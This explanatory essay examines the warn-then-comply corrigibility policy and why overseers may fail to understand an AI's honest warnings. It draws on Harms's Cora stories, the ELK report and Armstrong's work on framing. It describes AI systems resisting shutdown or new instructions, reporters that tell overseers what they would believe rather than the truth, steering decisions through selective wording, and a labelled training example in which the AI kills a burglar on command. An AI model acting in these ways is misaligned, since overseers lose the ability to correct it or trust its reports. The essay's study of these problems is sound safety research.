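# When Overseers Cannot Understand an AI's Warnings

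## The warn-then-comply policy and what it assumes

Under the warn-then-comply policy, an AI that expects an order to end badly states the harm it foresees, then obeys if the person in charge confirms the order. The decision stays with a human, who benefits from the AI's foresight. Researchers in AI safety discuss the policy mainly for future systems that would reason better than the people who command them. The policy has a weakness for such systems because a warning helps only someone who understands it. An AI might foresee a harm by reasoning that no person can follow or check, give an honest warning, and receive a confirmation from someone who does not understand what they have confirmed.

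### Principals, overseers and corrigible AI

In economics, the principal-agent problem is the difficulty a person (the principal) has in getting good service from someone who acts for them (the agent) and knows things they don't. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, borrowed the word "principal" for the person or group whose orders an AI follows and who may correct it. In Shapira's *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), a recorded discussion, Harms argued that the problem gets worse as the agent becomes more capable relative to the principal. An employer can dismiss an employee who misbehaves, but in his view nobody will have that kind of control over a machine that far exceeds people in power, knowledge and speed, so people will stay in charge of it only if it works to keep them there.

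The principal can be someone other than the person typing. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Harms gave the example of an AI whose principal is a company. The AI serves customers on the company's behalf, but refuses to help one who wants a bioweapon because that would work against the company. The overseer is whoever judges the AI's plans and warnings. This is usually the principal, though a large organisation might give the job to its staff.

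A corrigible AI accepts correction, modification and shutdown, and helps its principal find and fix its mistakes. In *Corrigibility* (2017), a standard reference for the broad sense of the word, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says he wants AI systems that help him work out whether he built the right AI, keep him informed about what they are doing and spare him unpleasant surprises. Harms compares such an AI to a good personal assistant who comes back from an errand to say that a decision has come up and the boss ought to make it. An AI that lets people switch it off may still manipulate them, so an off switch alone does not make it corrigible. Weakness does not make an AI corrigible either. Engineers can alter today's models at will, but Harms attributes this to the models' inability to stop them.

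An intelligent AI is not automatically corrigible. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Harms therefore proposes making corrigibility the AI's only goal, an approach he calls Corrigibility as Singular Target. He thinks companies should stop trying to build superintelligence, but that if they will not, corrigibility is the least foolish thing to aim for.

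Correcting an AI also requires some way to tell when it has gone wrong. Scalable oversight methods aim to let people, often with AI help, supervise systems whose work they could not judge on their own. Christiano's own hopes rest on one such idea, in which people supervise the separate steps of an AI's reasoning while it learns to reason.

### How the policy works

Harms explained how a corrigible AI should treat a doubtful order in short stories he wrote in 2024. They concern Cora, a purely corrigible agent with some of the powers of a genie, and her principal, Prince. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) reprinted many of them without the names, as material for training language models, and labelled each one as correct or incorrect behaviour. Harms stipulated the behaviour in the stories, and no AI has been tested in the situations they describe. In February 2026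 he told 80,000 Hours that there had been basically no empirical research on corrigibility.

In the most relevant story, Cora has built a factory for Prince and realises that a toxic by-product is accumulating. She suspects that he will tell her to ignore it if she reports it, and that ignoring it could lead to deaths or environmental damage. Without acting on either suspicion, she tells Prince about the material, sets out the options she sees and the consequences she expects from each, and leaves the decision to him.

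Cora follows a procedure in the story. She works out what Prince means by his orders, as opposed to what they literally say or what he would want if he knew better. She then forecasts their consequences, warns him of the bad ones, and asks him to decide. If he keeps the order, she obeys it.

The by-product story ends before Prince answers, so the example of Cora obeying him comes from another story. In it, Prince wants a computer-chip factory built quickly and suggests that Cora copy herself to do the work. She resists at first, because any mistake in her thinking could spread through the copies and end with Prince dead or powerless. Prince insists, and she gives way "after triple-checking" that he understands the risks. She then tests every copy for flaws.

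In a third, harsher story, Prince sees a burglar in his back yard and tells Cora to kill him. She warns that a killing cannot be undone, so Prince could not correct her if he later thought it a mistake, and she suggests disabling the man instead. Prince replies that he wants the burglar dead, that he understands what he is asking for and that there is no time to lose. She kills the burglar as efficiently as she can. Potham and Harms label this correct, and add that such agents sometimes behave violently or immorally if their principal directs them to. Cora's warning concerns Prince's future power to correct her, not the burglar's life. Her only evidence that Prince understands is that he says so.

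Harms wants an AI to check with its principal when the stakes are high, and otherwise to do the job and report that it has done so. In one training example, the principal orders a new control algorithm for manufacturing robots, which the AI expects to raise both output and the defect rate. The AI installs the algorithm first, then supplies data on the trade-off and stands ready to switch back. Another of the reprinted examples, labeled "false", describes a factory AI that decides to run the machinery hotter without consulting anyone and within a week breaks parts that are expensive and hard to replace. Orders to shut down are a special case. Cora obeys them without protest, and without a warning if she is confident that Prince knows what shutting her down involves, because a reluctance to stop might itself be a product of the flaw he wants to fix.

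Plain obedience would not produce any of these warnings because, as Harms pointed out to 80,000 Hours, an AI that only does what it is told has no incentive to inform its principal about the world. Cora warns the Prince because he cannot correct her if he is uninformed.

Seth Herd, another writer on alignment, proposes a variant called "do what I mean and check". The AI works out what an instruction probably means, briefly summarises its plan and asks for approval, especially when the plan would have large effects. Herd compares this to an employee who, when first asked for a report, repeats back which report it is, where the information will come from and when it will be ready. This catches misread instructions with little effort. It is less suited to harms caused by the instruction itself, because an overseer who reads only a summary of the plan has to work out the consequences alone. *Problems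 with instruction-following as an alignment target* (Herd, 2025) adds that the AI should predict the likely outcomes of major requests before carrying them out. Herd thinks Harms's version is probably the better target, but that developers are more likely to aim for instruction-following because they already train for it.

### When a warning protects

A warning protects people if it gives them a real chance to avoid a harm that they would not knowingly have chosen. For that, four things have to be true:

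- the AI foresees the harm;
- it reports truthfully what it foresees;
- the principal understands the report;
- the principal can still change course.

If any of the four assumptions fails, the principal is no better off than without a warning, and possibly worse off, because they confirmed the order believing the risks had been disclosed. Even if all four hold, a principal may choose the harm. In one story, Cora discovers a euphoric drug that causes infertility, expects Prince to sell it and later deny knowing about the side effect, and tells him anyway. The policy does not protect against such a principal, and Harms does not claim that it does.

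The policy depends on the AI's ability to foresee harm. According to Herd, asking for predictions first would not be foolproof, but it would be useful in proportion to the AI's ability to predict. Cora notices the by-product only once it is building up. If she had missed it, her willingness to warn would not have helped the people living near the factory.

Whether an AI reports truthfully depends on its motives, and opinions about those differ. Harms distrusts what models report about themselves. He would train them by putting them in situations where they must actually let someone modify them, rather than by asking whether they would. He also wants the reporting to be proactive, since people may fail to ask the right question. Christiano was more hopeful in *Corrigibility*. He thought an AI could fairly easily predict that an overseer would object to being misled, and that this was much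 easier than devising the deception. He expected AI systems to get better at such predictions as they got smarter.

Whether overseers can change course depends partly on timing, since even a perfect warning comes too late if the factory's waste has already reached the drinking water. It also depends on whether the AI will accept new instructions, which Herd sees as a problem for his own variant. An AI rewarded in training for completing its latest instruction has a reason to resist any new one, which would keep it from finishing. Herd proposes standing orders that rank shutting down on command first, staying open to future instructions second, and the current task third. He concedes that this feels like a clumsy hack.

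That leaves understanding. The comprehension gap is the difference between what an AI foresees and what its overseer can understand of it. As an AI gets better at prediction, the check that Herd recommends becomes more useful, but the AI's forecasts also move further from anything its overseer could have worked out. Honesty alone does not close the gap, and neither does a working off switch, because people need a reason to press it. Cora makes an effort to keep her thoughts readable for Prince, but how well such measures would work against a large gap is an open question.

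### Grasping, assessing and weighing

Understanding a warning involves more than one thing, and the by-product story is simple enough to separate them. Suppose Cora's report contains a definite prediction: if the factory carries on as it is, the waste will reach the town's wells within five years, and about forty people will die.

Grasping the warning means knowing what outcome she predicts. That is easy here because Prince knows what a well is and what it means for forty people to die. He would fail to grasp it if he thought "toxic" meant that the workers should wear gloves, or if he didn't realize that the people would die if he did nothing.

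Assessing the warning means judging whether its prediction is true. For that, Prince needs evidence beyond Cora's sentence. He can send samples to a laboratory, hire someone who knows how groundwater moves, or look up how her earlier forecasts turned out. The case is mild because these checks exist and cost little compared with a factory. Without them, he would fully understand the warning but have no way to judge it. Scalable oversight is mostly an attempt to help with assessment.

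Weighing the warning means deciding how much forty lives in five years matter compared with the chips, the price of a filter and the cost of a delay. That decision can't be made by chemistry alone, and the policy doesn't allow anyone else to make it for the overseer. Someone can know and believe the number and still give it less thought than next month's deliveries.

People can manage one of these and fail at another. If Cora had instead told Prince that the compound would disrupt endocrine signalling in a third of the residents, her record might have given him excellent grounds for believing her, but he might have had no idea whether she meant a rash or sterility. He would have assessed the warning without grasping it, and so had nothing definite to weigh.

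All this makes Cora's triple-checking harder than it sounds. Harms does not describe what the checks consist of. She could ask Prince to restate the prediction in his own words, which would test whether he understands it but not whether he has good grounds for believing or doubting it. His assurance that he understands would be even weaker evidence, because people who have misunderstood something generally think they understand it.

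### An AI with no values of its own

Present-day chatbots refuse some requests no matter who makes them. Harms wants an AI that does not refuse its principal. He told 80,000 Hours that he was advocating an AI that is "not trying to do the moral calculus" and that trusts people to make good wishes. In their training examples, Potham and Harms mark as incorrect an agent that asks why it should kick a puppy instead of kicking it, and one that keeps secret a chemical weapon it has stumbled on. They also reject an agent that gives elderly patients more time when it was told to shorten waiting times at a clinic.

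Harms believes that MIRI's earlier attempts to design an AI that accepts shutdown failed because the AI also cared about something else, such as a good world or an assigned task, which gave it a reason to resist correction. On this view, removing the other goals would remove the conflict.

Warn-then-comply also removes a safeguard. Suppose Prince misreads the report on the by-product and tells Cora to carry on. An AI that cared about the townspeople might refuse, and they would survive his mistake. Cora checks with him and, once he confirms, obeys. Because she has no values of her own that would make her refuse, the townspeople's safety depends on Prince understanding the warning, whereas other designs can also rely on the AI's conscience. Harms can answer that a refusal is only as good as the AI's conscience, and that an AI willing to overrule a mistaken principal will also overrule a correct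 one. That is a fair reply, but it does not help Prince understand. The stories also leave open what Cora should do if she can see that he still does not follow after every explanation she can think of.

Potham and Harms want principals to be certified for technical competence, ethical grounding and decision-making ability. They also want technical limits that would block certain harmful actions whatever the principal commands. These limits would restore part of the missing safeguard from outside the AI's goals. But they would cover only the harms that somebody had thought to list, and a by-product that only the AI had noticed would not be among them.

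## Why an overseer may fail to understand an accurate warning

Harms says one way his own proposal could end in catastrophe is that an operator misreads the AI's warning and goes ahead anyway. He thinks careful use can deal with this danger. That might be hard even if Cora never lies, her forecasts come true, and she wants Prince to understand them. He may still not understand her because he lacks the concepts she thinks in, her reasoning is too long for him to read, or he cannot get the evidence she relies on.

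### Three sources of the gap

The waste in the by-product story was an ordinary poison, and Prince could send well water to a laboratory. Now suppose the by-product passes every test toxicologists know how to run, but Cora forecasts that it will kill about forty townspeople over twenty years because of its effect on soil microbes. Nothing will show in the wells for the first six years, and by then the change will have spread too far to reverse.

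Prince may lack the concepts needed to understand this forecast. Suppose Cora sorts soil microbes by a property that she discovered while learning to predict how soils behave. The property doesn't match species, diet or any other category in microbiology textbooks, and it has no name. When Prince asks what the by-product does, the accurate answer refers to that property. She can tell him that it "unbalances the soil", which he will understand, but that description also fits many harmless things.

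Even if every concept is familiar, the argument may be too long. If it had 200,000 steps, each of which a competent chemist could check in a minute, checking them all would take one chemist more than 400 eight-hour days. A chemist who checked a random 1% of the steps would have a 1% chance of catching a single bad one. A team could share the work, but then no member would understand the whole argument, and each would have to trust that the others' pieces fitted together. Researchers who study debates between AI systems call an argument obfuscated if it contains a flaw that nobody can find. Cora's argument has no flaw, but Prince cannot tell it from an obfuscated one.

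Or Cora may have no argument to show Prince. She may be relying on a pattern that has always held in the records of many thousands of soils. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a possible future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks to make predictions, and people know nothing about those networks except that they predict well. Prince could gather his own evidence by running the same factory next to a similar town for twenty years, but that would cause the deaths he wants to avoid. Cora's earlier forecasts could give him some evidence, but a record of twenty-year forecasts builds up slowly, and her success at predicting next week's deliveries is little evidence that she is right about soil.

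### What a short true summary leaves out

Cora's best one-sentence warning might be that if the factory carries on as it is, its waste will change the soil and about forty people will die over the next twenty years. The warning is true, and Prince understands every word. He answers that he will have the wells tested monthly and close the factory at the first sign of trouble. That would be a responsible way to deal with ordinary pollution, but it fails here because the first sign appears only after six years, when closing the factory no longer helps.

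Cora can add the deadline. Prince then orders a filter for the outflow pipe, and she has to tell him that the by-product also leaves through the chimney. He proposes halving production, and she explains that half the output would still cross the threshold for damage. Each correction is easy to understand, but he cannot work any of them out himself, because they all follow from a model of the soil that he lacks. He therefore depends on her to catch each mistake after he makes it, which she can do only if he tells her his plans. If he confirms the order without mentioning the well tests, she may never learn that he was counting on them.

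An overseer who fully understands the outcome an AI warns about, but not the mechanism that would cause it, can still choose badly, because the mechanism determines which remedies work and how long they remain available.

### The diamond in the vault

Forty deaths are easy to understand, even if their cause is obscure. Christiano and colleagues built their 2021 report around a case of this kind, in which people want to know a simple fact that only the AI is in a position to know. They published the report through the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that Christiano founded.

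*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a hypothetical vault that protects a diamond, with so many sensors and moving parts that the owner needs an AI to run it. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People look at predicted footage and judge whether the result is good. Another part of the AI learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage they would like. People can't follow most of these action sequences, but they can see whether the footage shows a diamond on its pedestal. A fake diamond would produce footage that looks just as good, and so would a camera that somebody has tampered with. More cameras would help only until the system found a plan that made their footage look good too.

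If the predictor correctly forecasts footage of a fake, its calculations must contain information about the swap. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge, and the problem of getting a truthful report of it is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. The owner could reject the plan without understanding how the thief did it if the predictor truthfully answered "no" when asked whether the diamond is still there.

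The obvious method is to attach a reporter to the predictor. The reporter is an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions about them. People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope it stays truthful in the hard ones. To show how this could go wrong, the report assumes that the AI and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows mark what depends on what. Fixing the values of some variables gives probabilities for the others. A person might track the diamond with a single variable whose values are "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The AI might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space.

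Two different reporters would then get full marks in training. One, the direct translator, finds the diamond among the AI's points in space and reports which of the person's options that location falls under. The other, the human simulator, uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. In simple cases the person's belief is true, so training cannot distinguish the two reporters. If the people who supply the answers make mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it copies the mistakes. If Cora contained a human simulator, she would tell Prince that the water is clean, because that is what he would have concluded from the laboratory results anyway. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model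 of the world and a human's.

Christiano and colleagues looked for a better method through a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker describes a conceivable case where it fails. The builder suggests that a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the footage herself, since she knows what she did. The breaker describes a reporter that reasons as well as anyone could using human concepts. It catches every trick a human operator might think of but misses an attack that corrupts the camera's memory through physics that no human knows. The builder then suggests that AI assistants do science on people's behalf until human understanding catches up. The breaker answers that training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than doing science, since a system that could explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation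 to train than one that merely predicts the fold. Finally, the builder proposes that people adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions. The breaker supposes that this model contains nothing corresponding to "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopted it could no longer say whether the diamond was there.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising the simulator for complexity, on the theory that it has to contain a whole model of a person, whereas the translator needs only a dictionary between the AI's concepts and ours. But the dictionary grows as those concepts get further apart. A translator that has to get from fundamental fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules, and so on up to people in a room could end up more complicated than a model of a person. The pressure to report what people already believe would then be strongest when the AI knew most that they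 didn't, which is when an overseer most needs its warnings.

The Alignment Research Center later ran a prize contest for ideas. One honourable mention in its *ELK prize results* starts from two worlds with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other it has been stolen while a hacked camera hides the theft. A human simulator must give the same answers in both worlds, so the proposal was to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening.

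None of this comes from a trained system. The breaker wins a round by describing one conceivable failure, however unlikely, because the researchers wanted a method that would work in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that the obvious method would succeed, since the predictor already has to understand the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer questions. They also thought some ideas, such as limiting the reporter's computing time, gave real reason for hope. So their report gives reasons to doubt that an AI trained on human answers will be honest about things the humans could not see, but it doesn't show that such an AI will fail.

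### Outcomes that people have no words for

ELK in this form covers only questions that people already know how to ask and that have unambiguous answers. Christiano and colleagues accept that important things may happen that nobody has any way to ask about. An honest warning could be about one of these things.

Suppose Cora forecasts that the by-product will kill nobody but will, over a generation, change the townspeople in a way that no human language has a term for. They will stay healthy and tell anyone who asks that they are content. In the earlier example, Prince knew what outcome he had to weigh against the price of the chips, but here he doesn't. Cora could say that he would consider the change a terrible loss if he understood it, but that would give him her judgement of his values instead of a prediction he could weigh himself. She is also in a poor position to make that judgement.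 In one of Harms's stories, Prince tells her to make the house look nice, and she asks what he means because she does not trust herself to guess his taste.

An AI can sometimes warn people well enough using their own mistaken concepts. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that knows viruses cause flu, working for people who blame it on miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, they say, the AI should agree that miasma was present, unless somebody poisoned the guests. It should agree because the pattern people explain with that word has a real cause. The warning "there will be miasma at the party" would then be accurate enough to keep people at home. But it would also lead a host to perfume the rooms and invite everyone as planned, which is the same problem the one-sentence summary had.

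Christiano and colleagues doubt that safety requires AI to explain such things. If AI keeps people alive, healthy and free to grow wiser, they can leave the hard questions about what is good to those who come later. In their sketch, today's overseer judges only the next day or so and uses the AI's answers to choose whom to trust with the decision after that, normally a slightly later version of themselves. That person chooses in the same way, and after many such steps somebody understands the question that today's overseer could not. Prince would only need to keep the decision open, perhaps by not building the factory yet, until someone understood what his neighbours stood to lose.

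That is a good answer to warnings about the distant future. It works only if people can avoid the harm without giving up too much while they learn, and if each step in the chain goes well. The report admits that errors could build up, but argues that people without AI run the same risk whenever they make choices that shape who they will be tomorrow. It also admits that human growth can go wrong in very many ways without anything looking wrong to the humans.

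### Whether checking is easier than producing

Prince's position would be much better if he could check a forecast with less effort than Cora needed to make it. People can often check work more easily than they could produce it. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, takes far less time than solving it. In 2022, Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, disagreed on several points, including whether the same holds for the work of an AI that is smarter than its overseers.

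Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that people cannot inspect a powerful AI's plan and determine whether its results will be good. The paper lists reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. A powerful AI's plan takes effect through the real world, much of which we do not understand, and it is valuable because it exploits something we did not know. If people could trace every effect of an AI's plans in some field, the AI would have to be weaker than humans in that field. He added that nobody could guarantee good results even from the plan of a hostile human of equal intelligence who was trying to fool them.

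Christiano replied within weeks, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, that Yudkowsky's claim was probably wrong and certainly overconfident. He wrote that checking is much easier than producing in virtually every field of research and development, and he expected that to hold for the contributions from AI that mattered most to him, such as ideas for making AI safe.

They disagree partly because they are thinking about checking different things. Yudkowsky has in mind a plan that must have no disastrous effect anywhere, while Christiano has in mind research, which colleagues can criticize and experiments can refute. A warning is easier to check than a plan because it names a particular harm. Prince can confirm it with evidence for one chain of causes, but to confirm that the factory was safe, he would have to rule out every chain that could lead to harm. Since Cora is assumed to be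 honest, he also doesn't have to worry that she is trying to fool him.

Suppose Cora designs a test for Prince. His laboratory staff fill a glass column with local soil, warm and feed it so that six years of change take six weeks, and check whether certain microbes die off. Prince could never have thought of the experiment, but a positive result would give him good reason to believe her without following her argument. Where such tests exist, Christiano is right. They may not exist for harms that depend on a whole town, or on how people will respond to one another over decades. Prince would also be relying on Cora's word that the column behaves like the valley.

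Christiano's reply is consistent with his report from the year before, which dealt with the worst case rather than the usual one. Harms's view falls somewhere between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's. He guesses that there is perhaps a 25 per cent chance that people will need an AI to work at speeds and complexities beyond what a team of wise operators can verify, and he thinks the chance is higher if the technology spreads widely.

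### What an honest AI can do to be understood

An AI built as Potham and Harms propose has a reason to care whether its warnings are understood. Harms illustrates how hard this can be with the example of a preschooler, who can't really vet an adult's plans even if the adult sincerely wants the child to be able to. In the adult's place, he says, he would mostly do nothing, or keep the child safe until it had grown into someone who could correct him properly. He might spend days talking through something he could do in minutes. If the child insisted on making a rapid series of momentous decisions, he thinks disaster would be unavoidable.

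*Corrigibility Scales To Value Alignment* (2026), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, is more hopeful. The blogger argues that complexity alone is no reason to abandon corrigibility, because a corrigible AI is by assumption doing its best to inform the principal about the consequences of its actions. Someone who trusts a car mechanic to be honest can act on the advice that better wheel alignment will save fuel without following the mechanic's reasoning. The blogger grants that complexity removes one important way of checking honesty, but points to others, including evidence from inside the AI.

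A commenter on *Corrigibility Scales To Value Alignment* replied that an AI doing its best "does not imply it is successful". As an AI's actions grow more complex, its errors about what the principal meant do too, and some may stay hidden until it is too late to correct them. The mechanic example is also an easy case, because the driver knows what saving fuel means, can measure it at the pump, and can ask another garage. It supports the blogger where the outcome is easy to understand and only the assessment is hard, as with the forty deaths. It doesn't cover a driver who cannot understand what the mechanic is predicting, even if the mechanic is honest.

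The blogger expects principals to become more capable too, because an increasingly smart AI will help them and they will learn more about it as they go. With enough help, the blogger thinks, most people's instructions will converge on what they really want. They would then give fewer orders that they regret, so warnings would matter less. The commenter objects that a corrigible AI does what its principal means, and will carry out an order even when it correctly believes that the principal will regret it. To the extent that it acts on what the principal wants instead, it takes on the problem of learning human values that corrigibility was supposed to avoid. The blogger is also unsure how to analyse the danger that principals get used to approving whatever the AI proposes.

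Harms gives Cora specific ways to stay understandable. She keeps a searchable journal of her thoughts in English, because Prince reads English best. The main entries record her thinking as authentically as she can, and explanations for Prince go in a separate section. When a line of thought needs a lot of explaining, she takes it as a sign that her worldview may be drifting from his. In one story she notices this happening with biology and medicine, and warns Prince that he may lose the ability to correct her if they do nothing. She suggests teaching him some basic biology, writing a book about her current view, and then deliberately forgetting some of her more fringe beliefs to return to a more mainstream outlook. She starts only once he agrees, because reshaping her own mind unasked could magnify a flaw in a way he would struggle to notice.

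This is the most concrete proposal so far for Cora's side of the problem, but each part of it has a drawback. Lessons and books take Prince's time, and he may want the factory this year. They help most when he lacks a concept that Cora can put into words. If explaining takes more work than predicting, as the protein example suggests, her teaching will fall further behind her knowledge the faster she learns.

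Forgetting has a more serious drawback. Suppose one of her fringe beliefs concerns the unnamed property of soil microbes. Once she has forgotten it, Prince can follow all her thinking about soil, but she no longer foresees the forty deaths and can't warn the town. She could warn him about this factory before forgetting, but then she couldn't warn him about the next one. Prince must also decide whether to let her forget beliefs that he doesn't understand, so he has to rely on her summary of their value. An AI that accepted this limit every time would be safer to oversee but less useful, and Harms expects that beyond a certain scale and intensity corrigible agents become either unacceptably dangerous or totally useless. He wants the AI to slow down to a level at which its principal still has genuine power over it. If a principal insists on going faster than anyone can verify, he considers that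 the principal's fault. That may be fair, but the harm would fall on the people downstream of the factory.

### Whether any other target does better

The post on the Bayesian Investor blog also defends corrigibility by arguing that a preschooler who can't vet a corrigible AI's plans would do no better at training an AI to share a preschooler's values, or at writing good rules for one to follow. It adds that evaluating a corrigible AI's honesty isn't obviously harder than evaluating whatever people would need to check in an AI with values of its own. The blogger sees no stage at which switching from corrigibility to another target would reduce the risk, and suspects that most doubts about corrigibility reflect the worry that a human will be in charge.

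Some readers accepted the worry but drew the opposite conclusion. One preferred value learning, in which an AI works out what humans value and acts on it. This reader argued that if two hostile powers each had a corrigible superintelligence, each AI would pursue its principal's side of the conflict with superhuman skill but no more wisdom than the principal. An AI that had learned human values, in this reader's view, would know not to let anyone wipe out humanity. Another reader asked whether the preschooler would be any good at building a corrigible AI either, and concluded that the child was in deep trouble. The commenter who doubted that the AI would succeed in informing people had read Harms as claiming that corrigibility had a high chance of working, which is a much stronger claim than that it is the least bad option.

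I would not settle this by the preschooler alone, because the two targets demand understanding at different times.

With value learning, people have to judge once, or a few times, whether the AI's values are good enough to act on, and a mistake may be permanent because the AI may resist correction. Under warn-then-comply, they have to understand a warning every time an order is dangerous, but if they survive a mistake, they can do better with the next order. An AI with good values would save Prince's town from his mistake, but one with subtly wrong values might poison the town without mentioning it and might not stop when he told it to.

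The blogger adds that corrigibility puts off the problem of specifying values until better AI help is available. Herd argues similarly in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*. He concedes that an AI that follows instructions makes everyone's safety depend on humans, whom he calls notoriously unreliable and who might accidentally give catastrophic instructions. But he sees such an AI as a stepping stone that has to work only until people have used it to learn how to give an AI good values. That would shorten the time during which safety depended on people understanding warnings. However, their instructions during that time would include how to build the AI's successor, and few warnings would be harder to assess than one about those instructions.

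## How the wording of a warning can settle the decision

An overseer who cannot judge whether a forecast is true still has to respond to it, and may have little to go on except how the AI presented it. Framing is the selection, order and wording of true information, when these affect people's decisions. Psychologists have measured its effects for decades. If Prince can't assess what Cora tells him, her choice between two accurate sentences may decide what happens to the town, even though he gives the order.

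### Four true warnings about one factory

Suppose the by-product causes a serious kidney disease. In an ordinary year 2 in every 10,000 people get the disease from other causes, and Cora forecasts that 4 in 10,000 will get it once the factory is running. The town has 50,000 residents, so the number of new patients would rise from 10 a year to 20. Closing the factory would cost 1,200 jobs. Prince knows what kidney disease is, but he has no way to check the forecast. Cora could warn him in any of these ways:

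- "The factory will double the townspeople's risk of kidney disease."
- "In any year, 99.96% of the townspeople will be unaffected."
- "Ten more people will fall ill every year."
- "Closing the factory would put 1,200 people out of work. Keeping it open will mean ten more cases of kidney disease a year."

If Prince hears that the risk will double, he will probably think about closing the factory. But the warning would also be true if the risk rose from one in a billion to two in a billion, which would give the town one extra patient every 20,000 years.

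The 99.96% figure encourages him to carry on. It barely counts as a warning because it comes without the figure for the town without the factory, which is 99.98%. Even someone who saw both might take them for the same number.

"Ten more people" may lead him to picture the patients and perhaps to ask who they will be. Nobody could tell him, even afterwards, because the ten people the factory made ill would look just like the ten who would have fallen ill anyway. The number also depends on the period Cora chose. It would be 300 over thirty years and less than one over a month.

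Mentioning the jobs first encourages him to see the patients' disease as a trade-off for 1,200 jobs. It also suggests that he must either close the factory or accept the disease. If a filter would stop the by-product with the loss of a week's output, he would have weighed the wrong pair of options even though everything he heard was true.

If Prince had the two rates and the population, he could work out the doubling, the 99.96% and the ten patients himself, and Cora's choice among them would matter much less. Suppose instead that he hears only one sentence, and would close the factory if it was about the doubling but keep it open if it was about the 99.96%. Cora knows him well enough to predict both responses, so by choosing the sentence she in effect chooses the outcome. She can't avoid this by trying to be neutral. If she picked a sentence at random, the outcome would depend on chance,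 and if she said nothing, he would go ahead without a warning. Her wording would make no difference only if he already had a firm view, for example that any factory that makes people ill should close.

Cora could say all four sentences, which would be better than saying one. But she has to say one of them first, and Prince may stop listening after it. The four also leave out other facts she could mention, such as how old the patients will be or how many people die on the town's roads each year.

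### The valet and the photo albums

A human servant can have the same kind of power. In *The limits of corrigibility*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2018) imagined an ageing billionaire who wants to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums to help him decide. The billionaire won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can favour one grandnephew by putting good pictures of him on top. Armstrong calls this clearly manipulative. Manipulation is influence on someone's beliefs or wishes that bypasses their judgement, though people disagree about where it begins. A better valet would bring a representative selection, and an even better one would first ask what the billionaire wants to base his decision on.

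Even a careful valet faces hard choices. Suppose the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it if gently coaxed. Armstrong asks whether the valet should coax him, and whether he should choose photos that show flattery if the coaxing fails. If the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but misremembers it, the valet must choose whether to serve the man as he is, as he was, or as he thinks he was. The valet has even more power if the billionaire wants to give to charity instead and asks him what makes a charity good. He could stress administrative costs or appeal to the billionaire's emotions, and either would fit the man's vague ideas.

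For warnings, asking people in advance what they want to know works better than sampling. A valet can take every twentieth photo as a representative sample, but nobody can say what a fair sample of the true sentences about a factory would be. Prince could instead tell Cora, before any particular factory is in question, that he always wants the number of cases with and without the factory, the number of people exposed, and the cost of each way to prevent the harm. Neither of them would then be choosing the format to suit an answer. This rule would cover kidney disease well, but it would not cover a kind of harm that Prince had not thought of when he made it.

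Armstrong thinks an AI could learn to avoid trickery, threats, emotional abuse and slanted information. He doubts that this would achieve much if the AI could convince anyone of anything in a gentle and enjoyable hour's conversation. He concludes that people have to define corrigibility by its outcome, comparing what the human ends up doing, believing and valuing with some idealised version. The AI would then have to work out the human's true values, or at least a range of acceptable outcomes. Corrigibility would add little after that, because the AI could pursue those values directly.

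Ideally, a warning would lead Prince to give the order he would give if he fully understood the forecast. Cora can't predict that order without knowing how he would weigh ten patients against 1,200 jobs, so Armstrong's argument applies here too. But if she predicts that he would respond differently to two true wordings of the same facts, she can tell him so. He would learn that he hasn't yet decided how much ten patients matter to him, and the decision would still be his.

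Armstrong was also working on weaker aids, which he compared to training wheels. One was a second AI that reveals anything bad that an outcome may hide. Prince could use such an AI to point out that the 99.96% would be 99.98% without the factory. Armstrong did not claim that these aids solve the problem in theory. He wrote that, at best, they turn an AI's manipulation of people into a random walk instead of a push towards a goal. That would be an improvement over many decisions, though chance would still settle some of them.

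### Asking the AI what it is trying to achieve

Commenting on Armstrong's essay, Christiano proposed judging an AI by what it is trying to do, rather than by a list of bad methods or by long-term outcomes. He would not want his AI to make him value something without his knowing, however pleasant the conversation, so he would ask it, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If it said that it wanted him to believe something, he would tell it that it had misunderstood him, and it would change its behaviour. If it gave a misleading answer, he would probably notice an inconsistency after a few related questions, unless it told an elaborate set of lies. That would be a much more brazen failure than a pleasant but slanted conversation. Christiano was optimistic about the test because he saw no middle ground between an AI that behaves corrigibly and one that is constructing an elaborate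 deception. He agreed that nobody had defined corrigibility precisely or had a training method that they believed would ensure it.

The test would help against an AI that knows it is steering. If Prince asks Cora why she put the jobs first, and she says she expected this to keep the factory open, he knows to ask for the facts in another order.

Armstrong replied that this was a better version of corrigibility than he had seen, but that it depended heavily on the AI successfully informing the human. He wrote that it is trivial to mislead someone with truthful answers. If the billionaire asked what the conversation was for, the AI could say that it was allowing him to write his will to the best of his abilities, as its programming specified, and this "wouldn't even be a lie". Cora could likewise say of all four warnings that she was trying to inform Prince about the disease. Prince would have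 to ask which other wordings she had considered and how she expected him to respond to each. An honest AI would tell him, but he would have to realise that the wording mattered before he would think to ask.

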